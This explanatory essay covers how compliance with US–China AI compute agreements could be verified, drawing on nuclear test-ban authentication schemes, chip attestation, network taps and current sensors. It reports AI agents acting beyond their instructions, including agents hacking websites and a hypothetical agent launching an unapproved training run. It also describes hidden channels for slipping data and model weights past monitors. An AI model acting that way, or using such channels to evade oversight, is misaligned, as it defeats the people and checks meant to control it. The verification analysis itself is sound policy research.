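# Verifying compliance with AI agreements when the evidence of breach comes from interested parties

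## What breach evidence is and who has a stake in it

Arms control agreements usually include some means of checking that the parties comply, and proposals to limit advanced AI borrow the idea. The most obvious target for a limit is training, in which a developer builds a model by running an enormous computation on thousands of specialised chips. States would cap their largest training runs, or at least declare them, and someone would check that they had done so. Breach evidence is any information that helps establish whether a party broke the agreement, such as a record from a chip, a satellite image of a data centre, or testimony from an engineer who worked there. Almost everyone who could supply it stands to gain or lose from the verdict, including the accused state, its rivals, AI companies, chip makers, paid auditors and insiders. No states have published a binding AI agreement with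 international verification, so practical experience with this kind of evidence comes mostly from older fields of arms control, especially nuclear weapons.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London verification centre VERTIC, distinguishes monitoring, verification and enforcement, which people conflate in everyday talk. Monitoring is collecting information, whether with seismometers and cameras or through human inspectors. Verification is the wider process of gathering and analysing that information to judge whether the parties comply. Enforcement is what states do about the judgement, and verification is no substitute for it.

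Things can go wrong at any of these points. An analyst may misread a picture from a working camera, and states may ignore a correct finding because acting on it would harm them too much. The parties involved also have different roles. The host is the party whose facilities others watch and who may be accused. The monitor collects or receives the data and may make the accusation. An arbiter, such as a third state that the monitor asks to join in sanctions, has to decide whether to believe the accusation without having collected any of the evidence.

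In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) gives a deliberately demanding example of what this might look like for AI. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set quantity of computation on covered chips. A run above the threshold is a breach unless the state has declared it and the other side can monitor it. AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters keep tamper-evident records, in which later changes leave a trace. A jointly governed secretariat receives a narrow selection of these records, compares them with chip inventories, and asks for access to a site when it finds a discrepancy. The two states agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences will be. The agreement is modest in that either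 state may keep building larger models and gives up only the chance to surprise the other.

Under a rule like this, the monitor's job depends heavily on whether the host has declared a run. If it has, the monitor tests the host's claim about the run's site and size, and the host's own records are the natural evidence. If a run exceeds the limit and the host has not reported it as the agreement requires, the monitor has to find it first, and the evidence tends to come from outsiders and defectors.

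Undeclared computing also takes several forms. Daley treats a secret cluster as a problem of detection, and a run split across firms or countries as a problem of accounting and attribution, since each piece may be lawful on its own. Something similar to the second form already happens in ordinary commerce. Chinese companies have trained their models on advanced US chips in rented Southeast Asian data centres, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. A satellite over China would not detect such a run. The best evidence would be held by a data centre operator in a third country, which has a financial interest in keeping the customer.

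### State A accuses State B

Suppose State A and State B are both subject to Daley's rule, and State A accuses State B of an undeclared run. State A needs the help of third states for penalties to be effective. It presents three pieces of evidence. The first is a chip log, a file listing the activity of many thousands of chips over seven weeks, enough to cross the threshold. The second is a thermal satellite image showing heat from the rooftop equipment of a building that State B has registered as a warehouse. The third is the account of an engineer who left State B in the spring and says she worked on the run.

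State B replies that the log is forged, that the building houses a commercial service answering customers' queries, and that State A is paying the engineer. An arbiter can learn very little from this denial alone, because State B would say all of it if guilty and much of it if innocent.

Each exhibit leaves a gap that the others may not fill. The log gives the amount of computation, but a file alone does not prove where the chips were or that they exist. The image shows that a building uses a lot of power, but not what the power is for. Daley notes that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Only the engineer can say what the computation was for, and the arbiter has to rely on her word.

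The three items look stronger together than apart. UNIDIR and VERTIC call this effect synergy, and regard it as one reason why a would-be violator can never be sure of escaping notice. But the items strengthen each other only to the extent that they are independent. If the engineer carried the log out on a drive, the log and her testimony count as one source, and the picture of the warm roof is the only independent corroboration.

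### What each supplier stands to gain

As host, State B mainly wants a finding of compliance, and some hosts may even seek inspection to get one. UNIDIR and VERTIC mention the relatively rare case of a violator who uses the verification system to obtain a "clean bill of health". But State B also has a reason to resist inspection, because showing that a run stayed under the threshold might require it to reveal how quickly it can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. An innocent State B may therefore refuse access and look guilty as a result.

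The rival state gains from a finding of breach, which gives it a justification for dropping its own obligations and an argument for tighter chip sanctions. Yet State A may also withhold good evidence, because publishing it would expose an intelligence source or spoil a trade deal that it wants more. Different parts of a state can also have different interests. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was playing down differences between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions, which he had voiced himself. Two departments that disagree about policy towards China may well disagree about what a blurred image of a Chinese data centre shows.

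An AI company's interest depends on whose run is in question. A company under suspicion wants to protect its licence and reputation, while its competitors abroad would welcome a breach finding that loosened the limits on them. An episode from October 2026 gives some idea of how such a dispute unfolds when nobody can judge it. Researchers with roots in California reported that a "fleet" of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, was seeking information from a map app, and they linked the agents to the Chinese company Tencent. Tencent's AI division conceded some unintended browsing but said that its own review had found no deliberate targeting or coordination, and it traced the activity to tests of other companies' models. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) carried both accounts, along with the view of Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution that Chinese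 laboratories fear revealing anything that could hurt their reputation. OpenAI, by contrast, admitted that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Such an admission deserves more weight than a denial because it goes against the company's interest.

Chip makers know what they sold and to whom, and they could build chips that produce attestations, which are signed statements by a device about what it is or what it has run. But a breach finding involving their chips threatens their sales. Nvidia's H200, for example, is the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under US licence. A proven undeclared run on H200s would endanger that licence, while one on a competitor's chips would not harm Nvidia.

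Auditors want the next contract, so their bias depends on who pays them. An auditor hired by State B's laboratory has a reason to find compliance, and one hired by State A has a reason to find a breach, though both lose business if someone later exposes a bad report. Insiders' motives vary most. The engineer in the example may want asylum or a reward, both of which could depend on there being a breach to report. She may also have a grudge or be acting on conscience. Her former colleagues who say that nothing happened have salaries, and perhaps relatives, to protect.

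AI systems are an odd member of this list because, as Daley points out, AI is at once the object of such an agreement, a tool for monitoring it and a means of evading it. One model might sort State A's satellite images while another writes the activity logs in State B's data centre. It is unclear whether such systems have anything to gain, but the organisations that train and run them certainly do, and somebody chooses how readily a model flags buildings as suspicious. Agents that act outside their instructions complicate matters further. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, finds it unclear how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. The same difficulty would arise if an agent started a large computation that no official in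 State B had approved, because State B's denial would be sincere even though the run had happened.

### Five faults

An arbiter who distrusts State A's exhibits needs to know what might be wrong with them, because a remedy for one fault can be useless against another. The best-developed technical remedy is authentication, which proves that data came from a given source and that nobody altered it on the way. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons worked on authentication for treaty sensors, whose data neither side could be allowed to forge. The table applies authentication to the example.

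| Fault | What it would look like here | Does authentication help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabrication: someone makes up a record, image or testimony | State A's intelligence service writes the chip log itself | Yes, if real chips sign their logs and the signing keys are safe |
| Planting: someone places real objects, files or activity for others to find | State A's agents, using a front company, start a huge job on State B's chips | No. The log is genuine |
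| Selective disclosure: a party releases true material and holds back the rest | State A publishes the one hot week and omits a year of cold ones | No, unless the arbiter knows how many records there should be |
| Honest error: the material is real and the reading is wrong | Analysts take a busy commercial service for a training run | Hardly. The mistake lies in the interpretation |
| False denial: the host did it and says it did not | State B calls an authentic log a forgery | Partly. The claim of forgery becomes harder to sustain |

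All but the last of these faults can serve the host as well as the accuser. State B could fabricate logs of idle chips, or hand over complete records for only half of its clusters. One fault can also make another easier. Once arbiters learn that evidence can be fabricated, a guilty host can more plausibly dismiss real evidence as fake. Honest error deserves attention too, because State A may make an accusation in good faith and be wrong.

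### False alarms and missed breaches

A false alarm is a finding of breach against a party that complied. In a missed breach, the run took place but the verification system did not catch it. With a given set of instruments, reducing one kind of mistake generally means accepting more of the other. If State A's analysts flag every building with unexplained heat, they will find more hidden clusters but also wrongly flag more cold-storage plants and cryptocurrency mines.

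Daley's historical example is the failure to agree on a comprehensive nuclear test ban in 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the parties wanted inspections to settle doubtful cases. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismologists' estimates. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

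With AI, false alarms and missed breaches harm different parties. A false alarm hurts State B, which faces penalties for something it did not do, and it may hurt everyone if State A then begins undeclared runs of its own. A missed breach hurts State A, and a late discovery is not much better, because little can be prevented once State B has trained and copied the model. So interested parties argue about the standard of proof as well as the facts. Opponents of the test ban, for example, stressed that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but they assumed the conditions most favourable to the cheat and treated any remaining chance of undetected testing as a reason to reject the ban.

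Even if State B is innocent, it cannot prove that no run took place anywhere, and the more access it allows in trying, the more sensitive information it reveals. Daley describes a loop in which fear of espionage leads the host to restrict access, restricted access leaves doubt, and critics of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive access. Because innocent hosts also have this reason to refuse access, a refusal is weaker evidence of guilt than it appears. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often guilty hosts refuse than innocent ones, a ratio that nobody has measured for AI facilities.

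### What exists in December 2026

The United States and China have no agreement like Daley's. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that by mid-November the channel was not yet working and the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Even a working channel would carry messages between governments without testing whether they were true. It was also unclear what counted as an "incident" and who would sit at each end of the channel.

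Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person taking part. That claim rests on the word of one party, and no written statement released after the talks includes the understanding, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). The Chinese version is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reproduced Xinhua's wording, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. China's foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems, according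 to a Czech report, volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The report also describes a narrower precedent, the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, none of which concerns AI.

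TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be…* reported that neither government has said publicly how the Shenzhen understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments have also yet to settle which operations count as major. Compliance would be harder to check than with a compute threshold, because a training run draws power and gives off heat, whereas satellite images can't show whether an officer approved a strike or merely watched a machine order it. The evidence would have to come from the host's own records or soldiers.

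The prospects for anything stronger look poor for now. Daley's bargain depends on both sides preferring warning to secrecy, but in September Trump said that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up". Chan called an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on December 3 that even a memorandum on preventing accidents between the two militaries was still unfinished in November, and that progress was slow amid differing views inside the US administration. Trump and Xi were due to meet days later, for the fourth time that year.

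## The case for sensor data that no side can forge

An arbiter who can't trust the witnesses might do better to rely on a sensor. On this view, if no party can forge the sensor's data, the arbiter can ignore everyone's motives, even when State A supplies the record and badly wants a conviction. Gustavus Simmons developed the fullest version of the argument in the 1980s at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. He considered a ban on nuclear tests and assumed that both the host and the monitor would cheat if they could.

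### Seismometers on a rival's soil

Seismometers can record an underground nuclear explosion from a distance, but a small test is harder to detect. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2008) put the signals from such a test at well below magnitude 4, measurable only within about 1,000 miles. They travel mostly through the Earth's crust and upper mantle, which are uneven enough to distort or block them. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989), checking a complete ban or a low limit on explosive power would require stations 100 to 1,000 kilometres apart. In a country as large as the Soviet Union, some would have to be inside its borders.

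The monitor's instrument would therefore run unattended on land that the host controls. The monitor worries that the host will replace the data with a recording of a quiet day, and the host worries that the monitor will use the instrument to spy. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, described the Soviet position as holding that verifying military activities without disarmament was "tantamount to espionage". Encrypting the data would make the host more suspicious, because it could no longer read what was leaving its territory. Simmons needed a way to prevent forgery while leaving the data readable to everybody.

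Authentication must show that a message came from its claimed source and that nobody has altered it. In *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, Simmons added that it must also show that nobody has repeated or delayed the message. Repetition matters for a seismic station because a host country could resend genuine data from a quiet hour to hide a nuclear test.

Sandia built these ideas into its National Seismic Station, an unattended observatory developed in the late 1970s. The station divided its data into one-second blocks and used a secret key to compute an authentication word from the data in each block. It sent each word along with the readable block. The electronics were in a borehole near the seismometers, and any attempt to raise the electronics destroyed the keys. A shield prevented anyone from probing them with radiation, and the station changed keys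 automatically, using a stored supply that would last several years.

The steady stream also helps an arbiter detect selective disclosure, one of the faults described earlier. A station that sends a block every second should send 86,400 blocks a day, so the arbiter can tell if any are missing. The host can still cut the power, but doing so leaves a gap in the record.

### Why a shared key persuades nobody else

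In the simplest arrangement, the station and the monitor hold the same secret key and the host does not. Simmons (1986), in *The Practice of Authentication*, included a tiny example that shows what this achieves. There are two things to report and four possible messages, and the key determines which two messages are valid. If the two reports are "quiet" and "event", his example works like this:

| Secret key | Message for "quiet" | Message for "event" |
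| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | A | C |
| 3 | D | B |
| 4 | D | C |

Suppose the host has just set off a bomb and intercepts message B from the station. It wants to replace B with the message for "quiet". The key must be 1 or 3, so the right substitute is A or D, but the host can't tell which and has a 50% chance of getting caught. Forging a message before the station has sent anything is no easier, because each message is valid under only two of the four keys.

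Real systems make the forger's odds far worse by adding more redundant information. In a US military procedure that Simmons described, the sender and receiver held matching sealed packets containing a random suffix. The sender opened one, added the suffix to the message and encrypted both together. If the suffix has *r* bits and the encryption holds, an opponent's chance of guessing an acceptable message is 1 in 2<sup>*r*</sup>, or about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32 bits.

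The monitor doesn't face these odds, because it holds the key. It can look up the message for "event" and write that down on a day when nothing happened. Simmons treated this as an especially difficult case, in which a legitimate receiver forges messages using the information it needs to check them. The monitor can be sure that its record of an explosion is real, but it can't prove this to anyone else. If the host says the monitor forged the record, an arbiter can't tell which of them is lying.

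One option is to involve an arbiter from the start. In *Authentication codes that permit arbitration* (1987), Simmons constructed codes that let a designated third party decide, with high probability, whether the sender or the receiver had cheated. The arbiter gives the two sides different secrets in advance and can later work out who could have produced a disputed message. But both sides must trust the arbiter not to misuse these secrets, and rival powers may not agree on anyone they trust that much.

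### Signatures, and how to disown one

Digital signatures let someone check a record without being able to make one. As Omura explains in *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (1990), the signer has two mathematically related keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. To work out the secret key from the public one, someone would have to solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve in a practical amount of time, such as finding the prime factors of an enormous number.

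To sign a block of seismic data, the station computes a hash, a short digest of fixed length. Finding two messages with the same hash is practically impossible. The station encrypts the hash with its secret key and attaches the result as the signature. Anyone can use the public key to recover the hash and compare it with one computed from the data. If they match, the data has not changed since the station signed it.

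In Omura's description of Simmons's seismometer, a tamper-proof module inside the instrument signs each block of data. The signed data goes to the United States, the Soviet Union and perhaps a United Nations site, and all of them can read and check it. The Soviet Union can't counterfeit the data because it doesn't know the signing key. Omura thought this seemed to satisfy both countries.

Signed sensor data satisfies an arbiter only if nobody has the signing key outside the module. If American engineers loaded the key, the Soviet Union can claim that they kept a copy and forged the data, which is the same dispute that a shared key allows. If the Soviet Union loaded the key instead, it could sign a false record showing no activity that day.

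Even if everyone has behaved honestly until now, whoever owns the only key can also discredit the evidence after seeing what it shows. Suppose the host supplied the key, and the station then records an explosion. The host can publish its secret key, or arrange for it to leak, and point out that anybody could have signed that record. The signature is still valid, but it no longer proves that the record is authentic. The monitor could do the same with a key of its own if, say, five years of quiet data undermined an accusation.

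### Joining several channels

Simmons's answer came in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988). He joined two or more private authentication channels into one system, so that each participant has to trust only the part that it contributed. He claimed four properties for the result:

- No part of the data ever has to be secret from any participant.
- Nobody can produce an undetectable forgery unless all the parties collude.
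- No party can act alone to reduce the others' confidence that the data is authentic.
- Third parties acting as arbiters can be logically persuaded that it is authentic.

In a version with three keys, the host, the monitor and the arbiter each supply a sealed signing module, and all three modules go down the borehole with the seismometer. When the ground moves, the monitor's module signs that second of data, the arbiter's module signs the data together with the first signature, and the host's module signs the whole package. Everyone receives the same package and accepts it only if all three signatures are valid.

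A host that wants to erase an explosion from the record now needs the monitor's and the arbiter's signatures on a false block of data showing no explosion, and a monitor that wants to invent an explosion needs signatures from the host and the arbiter. The arbiter doesn't have to believe either of them, because it knows that its own module signed the record and that its key is safe.

If the host publishes its key after an incriminating record, the monitor's and the arbiter's signatures on that record are still valid. Publishing the key would mainly harm the host, because the monitor and the arbiter could then forge its signature and frame it together.

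Two keys would be enough for the host and the monitor to satisfy each other, but the arbiter also needs one. If the host then published its key, the monitor could forge data, and an arbiter without a key would again have to take somebody's word.

The table compares the arrangements. Here, denying a record means giving the arbiter a plausible reason to think it is false, and discrediting it means later doing something that destroys its value as proof.

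| Arrangement | Who can forge a record? | Who can deny a genuine one? | Who can discredit it later? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Station and monitor share a key | The monitor | The host, by saying the monitor wrote it | The monitor, by publishing the key, though the record was weak proof already |
| One signature, monitor's key | The monitor, if it kept a copy of the key | The host, by saying the monitor kept a copy | The monitor, by publishing the key |
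| One signature, host's key | The host, if it kept a copy of the key | The host, by saying someone stole the key | The host, by publishing the key |
| Three joined channels | Only all three parties together | Nobody, while the arbiter's key is safe | Nobody acting alone |

Simmons concluded that after nearly two decades of work "a complete technical solution is in hand". For the problem as he defined it, accusations of forgery do lose their force, because an arbiter can accept the record even from a monitor it considers thoroughly dishonest. However, the arbiter now has to join before any dispute exists and safeguard a key for years. A state that the monitor approaches only after finding a breach would have to rely on someone else's key.

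### The host's fear of hidden messages

The host also has reason to distrust the monitor, because it is being asked to let a foreign box transmit from its territory, and authentication could let that box send hidden information. At a station with a shared key, the host can read the seismic data but can't check the authentication word, which looks to it like a random number. The word could contain a few bits about passing military vehicles. The monitor could hand over old keys so that the host can check past words, but the host could then forge records for that period.

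Signatures help because the host can check them with the public key, but in some schemes they can still hide a message, since the same data has many valid signatures. El Gamal's scheme, one of the two best-known schemes at the time, uses a fresh random number for each signature. Whoever programs the box can pick that number so that the signature carries a message. The host finds the signature valid, while a recipient who knows what to look for reads the message. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

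Even a very narrow channel can leak an important secret. If the box chooses between two valid signatures for each block, it sends one hidden bit a second, or about 10 kilobytes a day. Some secrets are much smaller than that, since ten bits are enough to identify one missile silo among 1,000.

The silo example resembles the setting in which Simmons is supposed to have found the problem. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) describes how he discovered a hidden channel in the "missile shell game", a scheme for counting missiles without revealing their positions. The scheme was never used, which Simmons attributed to its high cost and not to the flaw. The story should be treated with some caution because the blog's author was still asking readers for another source and for an explanation of how the attack worked.

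The two sides' needs conflict. In Simmons's 1986 theory, letting the sender choose among several valid messages for the same observation can leave a forger less certain of the key. But a subliminal channel exploits that same freedom, so a host would prefer a scheme with exactly one valid signature for each block, which leaves the box nothing to choose. RSA, the other well-known scheme of the period, can work this way.

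The data itself could still carry hidden messages. Sandia National Laboratories was using 20-bit digitisers in its Norwegian seismic arrays, which distinguish about a million levels of ground motion. The last digit of such a reading is likely to be mostly noise, and a rigged box could replace it with an encrypted message that also looks like noise. Comparing the readings with those from the host's own seismometer alongside wouldn't reveal the message, because two instruments would never agree to the last digit anyway. Joined channels don't solve this, and they add another party's module, which is one more foreign device for the host to inspect.

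### When the sensor is the weak point

Simmons's 1988 paper explicitly assumes that a suitable data acquisition system exists and that deception is possible only by manipulating its data, for instance by forging, modifying or resending it. Under those assumptions, authentication guarantees that the record is what the system produced, but whether the record is true depends on the system and the ground around it.

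In the three-key example, all the modules sit in one borehole on the host's land, which makes physical custody a concern. The mathematics guarantees that a forger needs all three keys, but a host that could open the modules without setting off their defences might steal all three and forge data without anyone's collusion. Sandia's self-destroying keys and radiation shields were meant to prevent this, so the scheme's security depends on how well such measures work against a state with years to study them.

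The modules sign data that the seismometer has already produced. If the monitor built the seismometer, it could have rigged it to produce the trace of an explosion on command. All three modules would sign the false trace, and the arbiter would have three signatures on data from a single source. More stations would help. Waves from a real explosion reach different places at different times and strengths, so a fraudster would need to rig several instruments to produce consistent traces.

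It is simpler for the host to leave the instruments alone and change what reaches them. It can muffle its bomb in a cavity, which worried opponents of the test ban, or in porous rock. Sandia National Laboratories warned that ordinary quarry and mining explosions can be as strong as muffled low-yield tests. A station might record such a test accurately, with every signature valid, and still produce a trace that looks like a mining explosion.

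Experts also disagreed about how to read the traces. In the 1980s, some hoped that high-frequency signals would separate explosions from earthquakes, since one theory predicted that earthquake signals would fade faster as frequency rose. Sandia tested this with a seismometer at Nelson, Nevada, using an explosion at the Nevada Test Site and an earthquake of about the same magnitude. Both were 180 kilometres away and only about 20 kilometres apart, so their waves had travelled almost the same path. Contrary to the prediction, only the earthquake stood out from the background above 20 hertz (cycles per second). An analyst who trusted the theory could have mistaken it for an explosion, even with flawless data. Other recordings gave similar results, and in Scandinavia small earthquakes and mining blasts looked nearly identical. Sandia's researchers could not explain the disagreement and advised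 caution in using high-frequency data.

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Evernden and a co-author argued in *Physics Today* (1987) that analysts overestimated the size of Soviet explosions because they had not properly allowed for geological differences between the American and Soviet test sites. These overestimates, they argued, led to incorrect claims that the Soviet Union was cheating.

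Suppose, purely for illustration, that magnitude rises by 0.8 for every tenfold increase in explosive power, and that the rock at one site transmits waves well enough to add 0.3. An analyst who ignores the rock's effect will overestimate the explosion's power by a factor of 10<sup>0.3/0.8</sup>, or about 2.4. A lawful test of 100 kilotons would then look like an illegal one of about 240, and more signatures would not correct the error.

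Because the data needs interpreting, interested parties get a second chance to influence the verdict. Van der Vink and Paine, who studied the renegotiation of test verification between 1982 and 1990, concluded that opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainties in US monitoring and presented them as a fatal flaw in seismic methods. *Lies that stopped a test ban*, a 1988 polemic in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, went further and accused President Reagan and two of his cabinet secretaries of misstating what the data showed, whether deliberately or because others had misinformed them. Both pieces criticise the same camp, and the second is openly partisan, so they shouldn't settle who was right. But they describe a dispute over what genuine readings meant, which Simmons's scheme could not have prevented.

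The sensors were still useful. Sykes, in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (1982), argued that seismic networks could monitor a total ban very reliably and could identify even small secret explosions when the tester took extreme measures to hide them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, later found no clear violations of the test ban treaties and no known major failure of the international monitoring network of roughly 300 stations. That record would not include undetected tests. It also covers sensors in general, so it provides little evidence about whether joined signatures would have survived a serious attempt to defeat them.

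The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would authorise on-site inspections to investigate suspicious events, in addition to using remote sensors, but Baker judged that the treaty was not on track to enter into force.

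## Applying unforgeable records to AI chips and training runs

The chip log in State A's accusation was an ordinary file that an engineer on either side, or an AI agent with access to the same computer, could have written. A log that nobody could forge would be much better evidence. Simmons's approach doesn't transfer directly, though, because a seismometer is separate from the bomb it records, whereas the fullest record of an AI computation comes from the chips that perform it, which belong to the host.

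Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, worked out how states might deal with this. Their working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been through formal peer review. It concerns computations that occupy thousands of AI chips for several months. The host declares, in confidence, which clusters of chips it owns and what it runs on them. The monitor then has four things to check:

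- The host really did the work it declared.
- That work complies with the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- The host has no undeclared clusters.

A host that wants to cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks, so it will attack the weakest.

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four checks. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The other three are technical: signed logs from the chips, taps on the network, and analog sensors such as power meters. Other proposals share these ideas. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and lists checks both inside and outside the chip for four of them, including reports from RAND, the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in California.

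### Logs that the chips sign

Chip attestation starts with secure boot, which restricts a chip to system software that an approved party has signed. That software could record which code and data the chip processes and sign the record with a private key stored in the chip. The resulting certificate might attest that a certain model came from certain code and data. The chip could also keep a secure count of the certificates it issues, so that if the host deleted an incriminating one, the gap would be detectable, as it is when a block of seismic data is missing.

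A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their secret data without either seeing the other's. The monitor could use it to test a model without being able to copy the model. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used some of them in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic.

Chips might also provide evidence of their location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart (2024), describes a chip that answers signals from servers around the world. The delay in each reply would limit how far the chip could be from that server. But anyone who extracted the chip's private key could make it appear to be somewhere else. Nvidia's H100 already has secure areas that could support such a scheme, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of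 AI Compute* (2026).

The weak point is the security of the chips. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's versions of these technologies. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Baker and colleagues expect that the current and next generations of AI chips will not be secure enough for this job, and nobody can patch a flaw in the silicon after manufacture. They estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

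### Taps on the wires

Chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly. A network tap is a device that copies some of this data, and the monitor would compare the copies with what the declared work should have produced. Because the tap is separate from the chip, engineers could design it for security and fit it to existing data centres.

Baker and colleagues found this hard to do close to the chips. Tapping the links between individual chips would mean rebuilding proprietary hardware that moves about a terabyte of data a second. The links between servers are slower and easier to tap, but tapping them reveals less, and a single tap could still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The taps would therefore have to keep only random samples. Nobody yet knows how to use such samples to confirm reliably that a cluster ran only the declared program.

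*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design that avoids this by placing a monitoring device where the data centre's network meets the outside world. The design builds on the RAND taps and on the "digital perimeters" in the 2025 Oxford report, which would commit the host to a record of its cluster's traffic.

The device first overwrites any parts of each data packet's header that could carry a hidden message, and evens out the packets' timing, which could also carry one. It then computes a hash of the packet's contents and sends only the hash to the monitor. An optical splitter, which divides the light in the fibre, gives the host an identical copy of the outgoing signal, so the host can confirm that the hash is right and that nothing else has left the building. The host stores the underlying data, and the monitor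 later picks some hashes and demands the matching data, which a secure facility examines without showing it to the monitor.

When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. As in Simmons's joined channels, each side has to trust only its own equipment. This matters because a shared processor is hard to trust. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which Ilhan and others concluded that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

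However, the design targets results leaving the data centre and can't by itself detect a forbidden computation inside. It also assumes that the host has no other way to get data out. Even then, the answers an AI model sends to its users could contain hidden data. In the worst case Cankaya and colleagues considered, 200,000 chips fully occupied in answering queries could leak up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They thought a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but had not yet tested the design in hardware.

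Another option is to make some runs impractical, so that the monitor has less to prove. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links within each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text to users but not the far larger exchanges that big training runs require. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables but wouldn't need to see any code.

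### Power meters and current probes

Analog sensors measure physical effects of computation, such as power draw or heat. They reveal less than a tap, but they don't access the host's data, so the host may accept them more readily. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already collects data from over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors.

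Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one such sensor on a single Nvidia H200. Kimpson clamped a probe around the chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model only to the declared work (generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle), and the system raised an alarm when the current looked different for several seconds. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had inserted between stretches of text generation, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

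This result is encouraging, but the model on the chip was tiny by current standards, and Kimpson didn't test a host that adjusts its methods to beat the detector. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because the chip generated text for less than half an hour of those 8.8 hours and idled for the rest. The true rate during text generation could be as high as six an hour. Even at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips with probes would produce about 1,100 an hour, so a real system would have to combine readings before anyone acted on them.

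Earlier detectors learned from examples of training as well. Kimpson reports that two of them, built by separate teams in 2026, identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but their detection rates fell to between 43% and 88% against one kind of disguise that was missing from their examples. One team added a second test that brought detection back to at least 98%. Kimpson's method needs no examples of disguised training, but it does need a recording of all the declared work and nothing else. If the recording leaves something out, the system raises constant alarms, so the problem is easy to notice. If the host secretly trains during the recording, the system may learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm. The monitor therefore has to supervise the recording and run test cases that should trigger an alarm.

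### Who could falsify each record

Each layer moves the problem of trust to different people. The table shows the simplest version of each.

| Record | Who makes the device? | Who holds the keys? | Who could falsify the record? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed chip log | A chip company, which may answer to one side's government | The chip holds the signing key, and the company usually decides which system software is approved | The host, by breaking into the chip, or the company, through a back door or a copied key |
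| Hashes from a gateway tap | Each side supplies the parts that it relies on | Neither side needs the other's secrets, because both see every hash | The host, if data can bypass the tap, but neither side can change a hash without the other noticing |
| Power or current readings | The monitor, or both sides to a common design | The monitor, if its sensor signs the readings | The monitor, by inventing readings, or the host, by bypassing the meter or corrupting the reference recording |

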